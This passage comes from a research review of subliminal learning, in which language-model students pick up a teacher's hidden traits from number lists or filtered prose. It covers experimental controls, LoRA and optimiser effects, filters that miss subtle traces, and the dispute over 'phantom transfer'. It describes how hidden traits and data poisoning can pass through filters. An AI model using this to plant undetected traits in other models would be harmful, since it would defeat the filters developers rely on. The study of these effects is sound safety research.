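Accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance, but the student matched the teacher's spare outputs as well as before, and the two loss curves were visually indistinguishable. This is because removing the trait part multiplies the first-order progress on the distillation loss by $\sin^2\phi$, where $\phi$ is the angle between the distillation and trait gradients. At a cosine of 0.0075, progress falls by about 0.006%.

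Two students can therefore fit the same teacher equally well on the same data even though only one acquires the trait, so a student's fit to its training data does not show whether it has the trait.

The experiment's rule cancels pushes towards the trait but keeps pushes away from it, an asymmetry that may be a flaw. The student's loss on digits also rose markedly during training. A rule that removed pushes in both directions would give a cleaner test. The method is also hard to use as a safeguard, because it requires knowing the trait in advance and having data to compute its gradient. Kitkana and Arora tried a gentler remedy, a penalty that holds the student's spare outputs near their original values early in training and then fades. Accuracy fell only to 49%. The student learned digits more slowly under the penalty, then sped up again as it faded.

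### Teachers and students with different starts

In the digit experiments, shared starting weights seem essential. Li and colleagues' student scored 75% when it started from the teacher's initial weights and 9.5% when it started from different ones. The evidence for language models is less direct. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to all of a model's weight matrices and used the noisy model as both teacher and student. Transfer became substantially stronger, although the noise had barely changed the model's preferences. They conclude that much of the signal is carried by accidental connections in the weights, which only models with the same weights share.

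The broadest test of the condition is the cross-model experiment by Tang and colleagues. They used models from two families, Pythia and OLMo, whose developers had released versions with different random starting weights, different pretraining text or the same text in a different order. Tang and colleagues found that some Pythia models released as having different starting weights had the same ones, so they retrained two models to provide the missing variation.

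The table shows how many students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did, and how large those students' gains were over the matched control. All transfer here is through number lists.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (points) | Largest gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
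| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| OLMo, different initial weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
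| Different sizes (Pythia-160M and 410M) | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

"Initial weights" here means the random weights before pretraining. The theorem requires the two models to have the same weights when distillation begins, so only the "same model" rows meet this condition. Two Pythia models that start pretraining with identical weights but train on the same text in a different order end up with different weights.

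Every row shows more transfer than chance would produce. In Pythia pairs that differed in both respects, for example, 5,010 students beat every control, while chance would produce more than 586 only 5% of the time. A shared start is therefore not necessary for transfer between language models, but it helps a great deal. In Pythia, changing the data order cuts the median gain by a factor of six, even when students that failed to beat the controls are left out. The largest gains often came after long training that had also damaged the student's general ability to model language.

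None of this contradicts the theorem, which gives a condition under which a first step points the right way but doesn't cover other cases. In the two-weight example, a student with a different encoding could move either way. If encodings were unrelated, gains and losses should roughly cancel across many teacher-student pairs. Instead, the gains outweigh the losses, perhaps because models pretrained on similar text come to encode some things similarly, or because the lists contain traces of the trait's meaning that any model could pick up.

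Preferences transferred between models more easily with on-policy distillation. A preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. But with this method the student also learns from the teacher's probabilities for animal words, so much of the transfer may be ordinary learning of the word "bear". When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the loss, in a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, the transfer from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M almost disappeared.

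Transfer also depended on which model was the teacher. Pythia-160M passed the preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them. A failed transfer between two models therefore doesn't show that the teacher's data are harmless, since the same data might affect another student.

### Copying outputs without copying what produces them

Well before subliminal learning was reported, researchers had reason to doubt that matching a teacher's outputs copies the whole teacher. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found that image classifiers often failed to match their teachers' predictions, even when student and teacher shared an architecture and a perfect match was possible. When the researchers distilled a network into another of the same architecture using more and more data, the student agreed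 with its teacher more often but became less accurate on new images.

A more recent experiment separates a model's outputs from its internals more sharply. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The cities appeared only as code names, so each model had to work out its own map. The models differed only in their random seeds and reached nearly the same loss. They then all learned to give the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world, while the test questions mixed the two groups. Test accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%.

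Yang and Park used one of the best models as a teacher and two poor ones as students. In one condition, the students learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on ordinary pretraining text. Their top token then matched the teacher's at 83–84% of positions, up from 81%, and the KL divergence between student and teacher fell by half for one student and by four fifths for the other. After both students had learned the angle task, their accuracy on mixed questions was still 7%.

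In the other condition, the students learned to match the teacher's activations after the fifth of six layers. Their accuracy on mixed questions rose to 28% and 27%. Matching a student to its own original activations gave no benefit, so the improvement came from the teacher's map rather than the extra constraint. The matching continued while the students learned the angle task, and leaving out either stage of it removed the benefit. The result held in Pythia-160M, where accuracy on two-step questions rose from 25.6% to 40.3%, and in most settings tried with Pythia-410M, but only when the activations came from deep layers.

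The students' outputs became more like their teacher's, but what they could learn next did not. This does not conflict with the theorem, because the students had different seeds from their teacher. The trait tested was the ability to learn a geometry task, which depends on a detailed map of thousands of cities, and a preference such as a liking for owls may need nothing so elaborate. The students also had little left to learn from the teacher's outputs, since they already agreed with it on most tokens. But the experiment does show that a student that predicts the same text as its teacher need not have the same internal representations.

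### Rank, optimiser and amount of data

Even when teacher and student are the same language model, whether the trait transfers depends heavily on how the student is trained. Nief and colleagues went furthest, and argued that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. In their experiments, transfer rose with the rank of the adapter, peaked and then fell. Students of a teacher that preferred wolves named the wolf 1% of the time at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512, compared with 9% for the reference model. Full fine-tuning produced no transfer.

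Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with full fine-tuning, in three models. In their experiments transfer depended on the optimiser too. Students trained with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) reached a similarly low loss on the numbers but didn't acquire the trait. SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, while adaptive optimisers such as Adam rescale each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients. They traced SGD's failure to transfer the trait to a small share of the adapter's weights with very large gradients, which dominate SGD's steps and outweigh a weak, steady push towards the trait.

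One experiment checked the explanation by running Adam once, recording how much it scaled each weight's steps, and then using those fixed scales with SGD. The trait came back, even when the weights with the outsized gradients were frozen and all the others had the same scale. This fits slightly awkwardly with the theorem, which assumes plain gradient descent. Rescaling each weight separately can in principle turn a step towards the teacher into a step away from it.

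Other groups then got transfer under conditions that were supposed to prevent it. Morgulis and Hewitt replaced the teacher's system prompt with a steering vector, and the trait transferred under both full fine-tuning and SGD after they searched for suitable training settings. This showed that neither LoRA nor Adam is strictly necessary. It didn't explain why the experiments with prompted teachers had failed, because steered teachers probably give a stronger signal.

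Feng and colleagues supplied most of the explanation in November 2026. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, but the lowest ranks need a larger one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the peak disappeared and transfer fell as rank rose. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 different lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the trait strongly.

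SGD also worked given enough data. With the number of training steps held equal, a rank-8 student trained with SGD acquired the trait from 100,000 different lists but not from 10,000 lists repeated 30 times. A student trained with an Adam-type optimiser acquired it even from the repeated lists. Blank and colleagues' finding therefore seems to hold for small datasets but not in general.

| Study | How the teacher got its trait | Full fine-tuning | Plain SGD |
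|---|---|---|---|
| Nief and colleagues | System prompt | No transfer | Transfer |
| Blank and colleagues | System prompt | No transfer | No transfer |
| Morgulis and Hewitt | Steering vector | Transfer | Transfer |
| Tang and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Transfer | Transfer, with a much higher learning rate |
| Feng and colleagues | System prompt | Transfer with 500,000 lists, not with 25,800 | Transfer with 100,000 lists, not with 10,000 repeated |

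Feng and colleagues report each setup at the learning rate that gave the most transfer, after excluding students that no longer wrote sensible text. Their figures therefore show the most transfer they found at each rank, and a developer who picked a learning rate for other reasons might see much less.

### The simplest change that fits

These results are surprising because low rank is a form of regularisation, meaning anything that restricts how freely a model can fit its training data, and one would expect a restricted student to change less outside the task. Feng and colleagues tested whether other restrictions had the same effect. A rank-256 student barely acquired the trait from 10,000 lists, but when they added a penalty on the size of the adapter's weights, it acquired the trait about as strongly as an unpenalised rank-8 student, or more strongly.

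They propose that a restricted student fits the data with the simplest change. A student could get better at predicting an owl teacher's numbers by memorising thousands of small facts, such as that 571 follows 823 in one particular list. Or it could make one change that shifts its number predictions everywhere in the way the owl prompt shifted the teacher's, perhaps by learning something close to a single steering vector. A student with many free weights and few lists can memorise. A rank-1 student can't memorise much, and for a student with half a million different lists, memorising takes a more complex change than learning the general pattern. Both of these students therefore learn the general change, which also affects their answers about animals.

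The repetition experiments support this. Students trained on the same 10,000 lists for 40 passes could soon reproduce them, and their preference for cats rose slowly. At higher ranks, that preference stayed well below what two passes over 25,800 lists produced. The students had plenty of training steps, so the shortfall came from the lack of variety in their lists.

If the reading is right, it favours some of the four hypotheses over others. A bare word bias doesn't help predict numbers, so training on numbers shouldn't produce one unless the probabilities of "owl" and of certain numbers are linked inside the model. A general shift is a simple change, so a restricted student should be able to learn it. A conditional disposition, such as cheating only when nobody is checking, would presumably require a more complicated change and might transfer best at a higher rank.

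That last prediction is hard to test because nobody has an independent measure of how complex a trait is for a given model. In the digit experiment, where the trait is a real skill, Feng and colleagues found that transfer peaked at ranks between 8 and 64 and fell on either side. The fall at low ranks would make sense if very low ranks can't hold the skill. But "simple" can't just mean "low-rank", because full fine-tuning on large datasets transferred the trait through a weight change that was far from low-rank.

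A change that spreads from numbers to animals can still depend on a system prompt unrelated to either. Nief and colleagues trained rank-8 students on the wolf teacher's numbers under a system prompt that told the model it was ChatGPT. The students named the wolf 98% of the time when tested with that prompt, 13% with an empty prompt, and 1% with Qwen's default prompt. Feng and colleagues used the same default prompt in training and testing, so their results don't test for this dependence.

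## Controls that tie a change in the student to the teacher's trait

Almost any fine-tuning changes how a model answers open questions, such as what its favourite animal or colour is. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on number lists from 30 teachers, each prompted to love a different colour. Before training, the model usually answered "blue", which had 88.5% of the probability shared among the 30 colour names. After 43 training steps, blue had become less likely in 29 of the 30 students, and most other colours had become more likely. Someone who tested only the emerald teacher's student at that point might have credited the teacher for a rise in emerald, when most colours were rising regardless of which one the teacher had been prompted to love.

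### What each comparison rules out

Comparing the student with the reference model shows only that the student has changed. Comparing it with the usual control student accounts for changes that training on any number lists would cause, but the control student's teacher lacks both the owl teacher's love of owls and its system prompt. Any emotional instruction might make a teacher write slightly different numbers, and this comparison wouldn't reveal that.

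A placebo teacher gets the same treatment as the real teacher, minus the trait. Tang and colleagues made placebo teachers to match the bear-loving teachers in their on-policy experiment by fine-tuning the same base model on synthetic documents that don't mention animals. In one experiment, Zhao and Zhong prompted teachers to love two named colours, such as blue and indigo, and gave the control student's teacher a placebo prompt beginning "You love two colors."

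If the teacher gets its trait from a steering vector, the matching control is a teacher steered with a random vector of the same length. Any large addition to a model's activations disturbs the model, and a disturbed teacher may write unusual numbers. If students of randomly steered teachers also start saying "owl", the disturbance is enough to explain the effect. The control needs several random vectors, because a single one may happen to push towards owls or away from them.

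Comparison with students of teachers that have other traits also rules out the possibility that numbers from any animal-loving teacher increase a student's preference for owls. Cloud and colleagues included this comparison for Qwen2.5-7B. Van der Weijden and colleagues left it out of their replication because the original rates were near zero for all but one or two animals.

Sometimes a specific rival explanation needs its own control. Conmy (2026), in *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, studied Gemma-3-27B's habit of writing despairing replies when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong. A Qwen base model trained on Gemma's answers to 20,000 assorted prompts became more negative than one trained on Llama's answers. To test whether this was because the student had come to think it was Gemma, and knew from pretraining that Gemma is gloomy, Conmy removed every answer that mentioned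 Gemma, Google or related names and trained again. The new student no longer identified itself as Gemma, but it was just as negative. Students of Gemma also scored higher for negativity per character, so longer answers don't explain the difference.

### Filters and the traces they miss

None of these comparisons detects leakage, meaning content related to the trait in the carrier data. If a teacher that prefers owls mentions them in its answers, its student will show a stronger preference for owls than every control. The teacher's trait will have caused the difference, but through ordinary learning from those mentions.

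A format filter can easily keep overt references to the trait out of number lists, and the lists themselves show little sign of it. In the replication by van der Weijden and colleagues, a classifier could barely distinguish a panda-loving teacher's lists from control lists. Ordinary prose is much harder to filter. A rule-based filter searches for listed words, so it misses any allusion not on its list. A model acting as judge can catch allusions, but which ones it catches depends on the model used, the information it has about the trait and how suspicious an answer must look to be removed.

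Asking the same judge repeatedly helps surprisingly little. Conmy removed every answer the judge flagged in any of several passes, which nearly doubled the number removed, from 1,011 to 1,988. The student's average negativity fell only from 0.68 to 0.63 on a ten-point scale, and the ranges across training seeds overlapped. Most of the additional answers removed were borderline.

Filtering can also make the two datasets differ. A filter for owl references removes more answers to questions about forests than to questions about tax, and it may remove more of these forest answers from the owl teacher's data than from the control's. Both datasets should therefore go through the same filter and end up with the same prompts.

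### The dispute over phantom transfer

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) presents the hardest case for filters so far. Its teachers were prompted to like Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom, and wrote short answers to ordinary instructions. A filter with about 100 word patterns per target removed obvious references. A model judge that knew the target then rated each remaining answer three times, and an answer was removed if any rating was above zero.

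The Gemma teacher's liking for Reagan still passed to students from other model families. After training on the teacher's filtered answers, a Llama-3.1-8B student mentioned Reagan in 74% of its answers to questions about favourite leaders and a Qwen3-14B student in 96%, though a Gemma 4 student did so in only 6%. Control students, trained on answers from the same teacher model without the liking, mentioned him in 0%. Transfer through number lists is usually tiny between different models, so the transfer here seemed to have a different cause.

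The most likely explanation is that the answers still carried meaning. In an earlier post, *Subliminal Learning Across Models* (2025), the same researchers conceded that their text had associations with the targets. A teacher with a preference for New York kept recommending public transport as a solution to climate change, and one with a preference for Stalin often used the phrase "forging ahead". Some students acquired a preference for something related to the target instead, such as Lenin instead of Stalin, or Eastern Orthodoxy instead of Catholicism. A commenter explained the method to Claude Opus 4.5 and showed it a thousand answers from each dataset, with the overt ones removed. Claude roughly identified three of the five targets. When the researchers asked Claude about those three datasets without explaining the method, it identified only one.

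Conmy asked whether the filters had missed associations such as London with rain or fish and chips. According to Feng and colleagues, Casademunt and colleagues later found that the data do contain subtle traces of the preferences, which model judges and people can often identify by reading.

Feng and colleagues searched the Catholicism data for a list of words that suggest Catholicism without naming it, such as "grace" and "reverence", and found one in about 1 of every 200 answers. They then gave a sample of the answers to a different judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, with the original judging instructions. It rejected about half of the answers with a listed word and 2% of the others. In 20,000 answers, it would reject about 50 with a listed word and 400 without one, so a word list alone would miss most of what the better judge caught. When they generated new data and filtered it with Gemini, rank-1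 students trained on it named Catholicism about half as often, although they ran this with only one seed.

In a follow-up post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, Draganov and colleagues reply that overt answers can't be the whole explanation. The liking still transferred after a judge removed whatever looked related to the target, and after another model reworded every answer. They add that they can't identify which part of the data carries the liking, even when they know the target.

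The rewording test is weaker than it sounds because rewording preserves any leak in the content. An answer that recommends public transport still does so after rewording. Rewording also had more than the marginal effect the paper describes. In GPT-4.1 mini, it cut the rate from 66% to 32% for Catholicism, from 78% to 24% for Reagan and from 59% to 22% for Stalin, though the rate for the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%.

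The two sides are now fairly close. The revised paper suggests that different models learn the same associations between targets and subtle wording or framing during pretraining, and that the teacher's liking passes to the student through those associations. The critics call much the same thing leakage. It is still unclear how much of it a better judge could remove. Either way, these students probably learned from what the answers meant, so we can infer little from the result about students trained on numbers.

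### Paraphrases that keep the meaning

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, kept the meaning of the text fixed, which makes leakage much less likely. They wrote 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, for example about microscopes, and had GPT-4.1 nano paraphrase them under a system prompt to love a particular animal. A judge scored each paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1, and they discarded any that scored 0.95 or below or contained words linked to the animal. A second judge disagreed with about 2% of the accepted paraphrases. The students were fresh copies of GPT-4.1 nano. Control students learned from paraphrases that the same model wrote without a system prompt, filtered the same way.

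Compared with the controls, students named the dolphin 19.1 percentage points more often and the eagle 11.1 points more often. They named the elephant and the wolf between 2 and 3 points more often. The 3.6-point increase for the owl was not statistically significant.

Gisler and colleagues then had the dolphin lover paraphrase insults to dolphins, such as one calling them "vicious bullies", and had an eagle lover do the same with insults to eagles. These texts should have weakened the preference if it was transmitted through meaning. Instead, the students' preference for dolphins rose by 18.1 points, almost as much as before, and their preference for eagles rose by 12.8, slightly more than before. Exposure to text about dolphins doesn't explain the rise. Students of the neutral teacher were trained on the same insults and named dolphins 34.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% before training,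 a difference that could be chance. Manual inspection of the paraphrases that the second judge flagged found seven that softened or reversed an insult to dolphins, or 0.3% of the accepted paraphrases.

This is the best evidence that a preference can pass through ordinary prose without leakage, but it covers only two animals, chosen because they had shown the strongest effects. The insults didn't make the neutral teacher's students like dolphins less, so they may have done little to counteract the preference. The confidence intervals reflect variation between the 50 test questions, not between repeated training runs.

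Both results can be true, since preferences may pass between different models through shared associations and between copies of one model through something that only those copies respond to. Gisler and colleagues didn't train a Llama or Gemma student on the faithful paraphrases, which is the obvious next experiment. If that student also developed a preference for dolphins, leakage would again be the most likely explanation.

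### Separating the teacher's trait from other changes

With several traits, researchers can make every student a control for the others. They train one student per trait, test each student on all the traits and arrange the scores in a confusion matrix, with a row for each teacher's trait and a column for each tested trait. A simple model of the scores is

$$y_{ijk} = \mu + r_i + c_j + \gamma\,[i=j] + \varepsilon_{ijk}$$

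$y_{ijk}$ is the rise over the reference model in the $k$-th score of student $i$ on trait $j$, and $\mu$ is the overall mean. The row effect $r_i$ is how far student $i$ scores above or below average across all traits, and the column effect $c_j$ is how far trait $j$ rises or falls in every student. The bracket equals 1 when the tested trait is the teacher's own and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma$ is the extra rise on the diagonal. The last term is noise.

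Take an invented example, with rises in percentage points:

| Teacher loves | Owl | Cat | Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owls | **14** | 10 | 3 |
| Cats | 2 | **18** | 1 |
| Wolves | 3 | 11 | **4** |

When every cell is filled, the least-squares estimate of $\gamma$ is the diagonal mean minus the off-diagonal mean:

$$\hat\gamma = \frac{14+18+4}{3} - \frac{10+3+2+1+3+11}{6} = 12 - 5 = 7$$

The cat student has the largest rise, 18 points, but "cat" also rose by 10 and 11 points in the other students, so only about 7.5 points are attributable to the cat teacher. The owl student's 14-point rise is better evidence, because "owl" rose by only 2 and 3 points in the other students, a difference of 11.5. The wolf teacher contributed about 2 points. The diagonal effect of 7 points is the average of these three differences, so it could be this large even if one trait had transferred strongly and another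 not at all.

When the scores are shares of answers, a student that says "owl" 50 percentage points more often has to say other things less often, which lowers the off-diagonal cells and inflates $\gamma$.

An experiment with the small base model Pythia-410M applied this method to three traits, the tendencies to write about business, politics and entertainment. The teachers were steered copies of the model and generated no text. Instead, the student was given 10,000 questions, each with two ready-made answers, and learned to prefer the answer that steering had made more likely. The estimated diagonal effect was 0.149 on a classifier's scores of the students' text (95% interval 0.061 to 0.238) and 0.284 on a measure of the trait in their activations (0.028 to 0.540). The first interval looks too narrow because it treats every scored text as an independent observation, although the texts came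 from only three students.

The next part of the same experiment used only the entertainment trait and paired teachers with students across five versions of the model, each with a different random seed. The results, with teachers in rows and students in columns, showed no clear diagonal, although students should have done best when they shared their teacher's seed. The models with seeds 3 and 4 could teach and learn the trait, but the others mostly couldn't. Data from the seed-3 teacher worked better on every student. The average diagonal effect peaked after 4,000 training steps and then shrank.

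Differences among teachers and among students may be larger than the advantage of a match. Tang and colleagues trained students from 13 pretraining checkpoints of a model on numbers generated by teachers made from the same 13 checkpoints. A teacher factor times a student factor, with a correction for how close the two checkpoints were, explained 95–98% of the variation in Pythia. A poor teacher paired with a poor student will then show little transfer even when both come from the same checkpoint.

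### When a related trait gains more

Zhao and Zhong filled in much larger matrices, with 30 traits each. Their score for a teacher with trait $z$ and an answer $z'$ is the average change in the answer's log-probability over ten questions $q$:

$$SL(z,z') = \mathbb{E}_{q}\,\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}(z'\mid q)}{p_{\text{before}}(z'\mid q)}$$

The experiment covered 30 combinations of model, type of trait, carrier and training method, with 900 students in total. In 678 of the students, another trait increased more than the teacher's. That trait was often closely related to the teacher's. For example, a teacher that loved emerald could increase a student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. Compared with a control student, a student whose teacher loved vermilion ended up about 54,000 times as likely to answer "red", 500 times as likely to answer "scarlet" and 1.2 times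 as likely to answer "vermilion".

A ratio of 54,000 is possible only because "red" was extremely unlikely at first, and log-probabilities generally exaggerate small changes in rare answers. But Zhao and Zhong report that rivals also often had higher final probabilities than the teacher's trait. After they subtracted the row and column averages, all 30 combinations showed larger gains within groups of related traits than between groups.

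Related colours separate only gradually during training. When the teacher loved vermilion, all four reds (red, crimson, scarlet and vermilion) at first rose together in the student, and red and scarlet pulled ahead after about 50 steps. Teachers that loved two colours produced similar competition. When the two colours shifted the teacher's activations in opposed directions, one colour ended above the control and the other below it in 58% of pairs, compared with 22% when the directions were similar.

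A student can therefore fail the usual test and still have changed because of its teacher's trait. These results also count against the idea that the student learns one particular word from the numbers. They fit better with a general shift towards a family of related concepts, with the student's existing tendencies determining which name it gives.

### Counting students that beat every control

Averages can hide transfer that occurs in only a few students, which is a problem when researchers try many training settings and most don't work. Tang and colleagues therefore counted *exceedances*, their term for students that beat every control.

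If the teacher's trait has no effect, a student is as likely as any control to score highest. With 19 controls, each student has a 1 in 20 chance of beating them all, so about 5 of 100 students should do so by luck. The actual number can vary a lot because all 100 are compared with the same best control. If that control happens to score low, many students will beat it.

A permutation test shuffles the labels "trait" and "control" within groups of comparable runs, recounts the exceedances, and repeats this 20,000 times. All ten of Tang and colleagues' number-list conditions gave the smallest p-value possible with 20,000 shuffles, about 0.00005.

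Such a result shows that transfer occurs in at least one of the settings tried, but not that it is typical or large. The gains reported for exceeding students are also biased upward, since these are by definition the students that did best.

### Ten animals, politicians and a model that barely responds

The replication by van der Weijden and colleagues is a useful check because it covers both traits that transferred and traits that didn't. The elephant, dog and tiger fell below the control in Qwen2.5-7B. The eagle, panda and phoenix rose slightly more than in the original study, and the dragon started higher and rose further.

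They also tested preferences for public figures. A Qwen control student gave Donald Trump's name in about 0.06% of its answers about politicians, compared with about 78% for the student of a teacher that loved Trump. Preferences for politicians transferred significantly more strongly than preferences for animals, while the apparent advantage for actors could be due to chance. Replacing numbers with chess moves weakened the effect, especially in Qwen. Ministral 8B showed almost no effect on either task.

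Some of these changes may reflect a drop in valid answers more than a change in preference. Qwen gave a valid answer to the animal questions about 99% of the time before training and in the control condition, but only about 50% of the time after training on numbers from a teacher that loved an animal. A student that gives valid answers half as often will name elephants half as often even if its preferences are unchanged. The published rate pools all ten animals, so it doesn't show whether fewer valid answers explain the declines for three of them. Students may also have named related animals instead, as happened with related colours in the colour experiments.

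Qwen refused 20–25% of the questions about politicians before training and in the control condition, and fewer after training on numbers from a politician-loving teacher. Fewer refusals could raise Trump's share of the responses, but even if every refusal had become an answer, his share would have grown by a factor of no more than about 1.3, which can't account for a rise from 0.06% to 78%.

### Dose and response

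If the teacher's trait causes the change in the student, a stronger trait should usually cause a larger change. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues steered two teachers at different strengths, trained students on harmless data from them and tested the students with 100 harmful requests. They report a transfer ratio, which relates the student's behaviour to the teacher's. In Qwen2.5-7B, the ratio changed continuously with the steering strength and reached 0.61. Llama-2-7B had a sharp threshold, beyond which the ratio was 0.25 to 0.32.

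A researcher who tested Llama only at a steering strength below the threshold could have concluded that nothing transfers. A smooth curve across strengths is also harder to explain away than one difference between two students. But stronger steering disturbs the teacher more, so this design needs randomly steered teachers as controls at each strength.

Tang and colleagues varied the dose earlier in the chain by removing statements of the preference from a growing share of the documents used to give their teacher a preference for bears. Transfer fell steadily and became negligible when all the statements were gone. However, the teacher's test score was a poor predictor of transfer. Putting the statements in the first person strengthened the teacher's preference but reduced transfer. Moving the statements from the end of each document to the beginning left the teacher's preference about the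 same but cut transfer substantially.

### Choosing traits, seeds and checkpoints

Even with good controls, researchers can mislead themselves by choosing what to report after seeing the results. Suppose a team tests 20 animals, none of which transfers, and accepts a 5% chance of a false positive for each. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

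Dropping a trait can be legitimate if the reason doesn't depend on the student. In the calibration step of the Pythia-410M experiment, steering towards a "panicked" trait had no effect on the model's text. A trait that the model can't express even under direct steering can be left out before any student is trained. Dropping elephants because the elephant student scored below its control doesn't meet this condition.

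Whether a trait fails to transfer also depends on the training settings. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for kangaroos didn't transfer in Qwen2.5-7B. Feng and colleagues got it to transfer strongly with a rank-1 adapter and a tuned learning rate, although a preference for leopards still didn't transfer reliably.

Repeating training with different seeds shows whether a result depends on the randomness of training, but it can't rule out a quirk of the dataset if every run uses the same data. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained each student with five seeds, all on the same 10,000 examples, so their result might not hold for another 10,000 lists from the same teacher.

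Researchers can also affect the result by choosing which checkpoints to use. The measured effect can rise and then fall during a student's training, as it did for the entertainment trait. It also depends on how far the reference model has been pretrained. In Pythia-160M, transfer through numbers stayed weak for much of pretraining and then increased sharply. A researcher who reports the best of ten student checkpoints should compare it with the best of the same ten checkpoints from the control student.

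Choosing settings by a measure that ignores the trait is better still. Feng and colleagues also repeated their comparison of adapter ranks using the learning rate at which students best predicted unseen number lists, instead of the one that produced the most transfer. Students with low-rank adapters still acquired the preference for cats and dolphins, but very little of the preference for owls or dogs transferred at any rank.

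## Tests that ask the student what it prefers

Most experiments score the student with the 50 favourite-animal questions from the original study, such as "Which single animal speaks to your soul?" and "If you could be any animal, which would you select?" Each question asks for a one-word answer. Varying the wording guards against a student that has learned a reply to one particular sentence, but does little else, because every question is framed positively and every expected answer is an animal's name.

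Morgulis and Hewitt treat the trait as a target string that only has to become more probable on the test questions, so even a word bias counts as successful transfer under their definition.

The text before the question can also affect the answer. In a forum discussion of the original work, one of the researchers said that Qwen2.5-7B showed the preference more readily when the question followed an opening such as "Here are 3 numbers". A student that names owls mainly after a list of numbers may have learned something tied to prompts that resemble its training data.

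### The reversed question

Asking for the student's *least* favourite animal should help, since a bias toward the word "owl" makes that answer more likely and a real preference for owls makes it less likely. Two reports conflict on what happens.

The first comes from a reader in the same forum discussion, who had trained GPT-4.1 nano on an owl teacher's numbers. The reader asked three questions and looked up the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer:

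| Question | First token | Before training | Owl student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite animal | "owl" | 65.6% | 92.9% |
| Least favourite animal | "owl" | below 0.0005% | 1.05% |
| Least favourite animal | "I" | 89.2% | 4.7% |
| Choose a three-letter word | "owl" | not in the top 20 | 1.5% |
| Choose a three-letter word | "joy" | 0.05% | 21.1% |

The reader couldn't tell whether the numbers had given the model a liking for owls or had only made it more likely to output "owl". The second and fourth rows do look like a word bias, but the factor by which the odds of "owl" rose varied by question, from about sevenfold on the favourite question to more than two-thousandfold on the reversed one.

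Part of that gap probably comes from refusals. Before training, the model began 99% of its replies to the reversed question with "I", "i" or "as", presumably to explain that an AI has no least favourite animal. The student began 42% of its replies that way. Among the remaining replies, the odds of "owl" still rose about 40-fold or more.

The main weakness is that the reader had no control student. Training on any lists of numbers might make the model less likely to refuse, or spread its answers over more words. "Joy" gained far more than "owl" as a three-letter word, although the teacher's prompt had nothing to do with joy.

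Blank and colleagues report the opposite for a cat student, which they say will never name the cat as its least favourite animal. They mention this in passing, as a reason to doubt that a link between certain number tokens and the word "cat" explains subliminal learning, and they give no sample size or control rate. If an unchanged model named the cat in 1% of its answers, there would be about a 60% chance of seeing no cats in 50 answers, so the result could be very weak evidence that training changed the student's preference.

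Their appendix does use reversed questions, but on steered models instead of trained students. A model steered too strongly towards an animal named it every time, even when asked for its least favourite. They therefore reported results only at steering strengths where the model named the animal in under 10% of its answers to negative questions. Because these low rates were a condition for inclusion, they can't count as evidence that steering creates a preference.

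Differences in strength may help explain the disagreement, though. The same vector can look like a liking at moderate strength and like a word bias at high strength. If students learn something close to a steering vector, two students could answer the reversed question differently just because one learned a stronger version. The two reports also concern different animals and models, so both may be accurate.

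A better test would offer pairs of animals, asking half the time which one the student likes more and half the time which it likes less, with the order of the names balanced. Let $\Delta_+$ be the difference between the student and a control student in the log-odds of answering "owl" to the first question, and $\Delta_-$ the same difference for the second. Suppose a word bias $w$ raises both, while a preference $v$ raises the first and lowers the second by the same amount. Then

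$$w = \frac{\Delta_+ + \Delta_-}{2}, \qquad v = \frac{\Delta_+ - \Delta_-}{2}$$

If the control student picks the owl half the time on both questions, and the owl student picks it 80% of the time when asked which animal it likes more and 35% of the time when asked which it likes less, then $\Delta_+ = 1.39$ and $\Delta_- = -0.62$, so the preference is about 1.0 and the word bias is about 0.4. A student that picked the owl 80% of the time on both questions would have a word bias of 1.39 and no preference.

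This test only works if the student responds to the word "less", which a small or damaged model may ignore. Researchers could check this with pairs that have an obvious answer, such as a puppy and a tick. They should also run the test at several amounts of training, because of what Blank and colleagues saw with strong steering.

*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) uses a multiple-choice test with three target animals (cat, lion and panda) and two distractors (phoenix and penguin). The distractors are included so that a student needs a clearer preference to stand out and is less likely to reach the maximum score. A bias towards the target word would still favour the target among five options, so this format also needs reversed questions.

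### Prompts where an animal would be out of place

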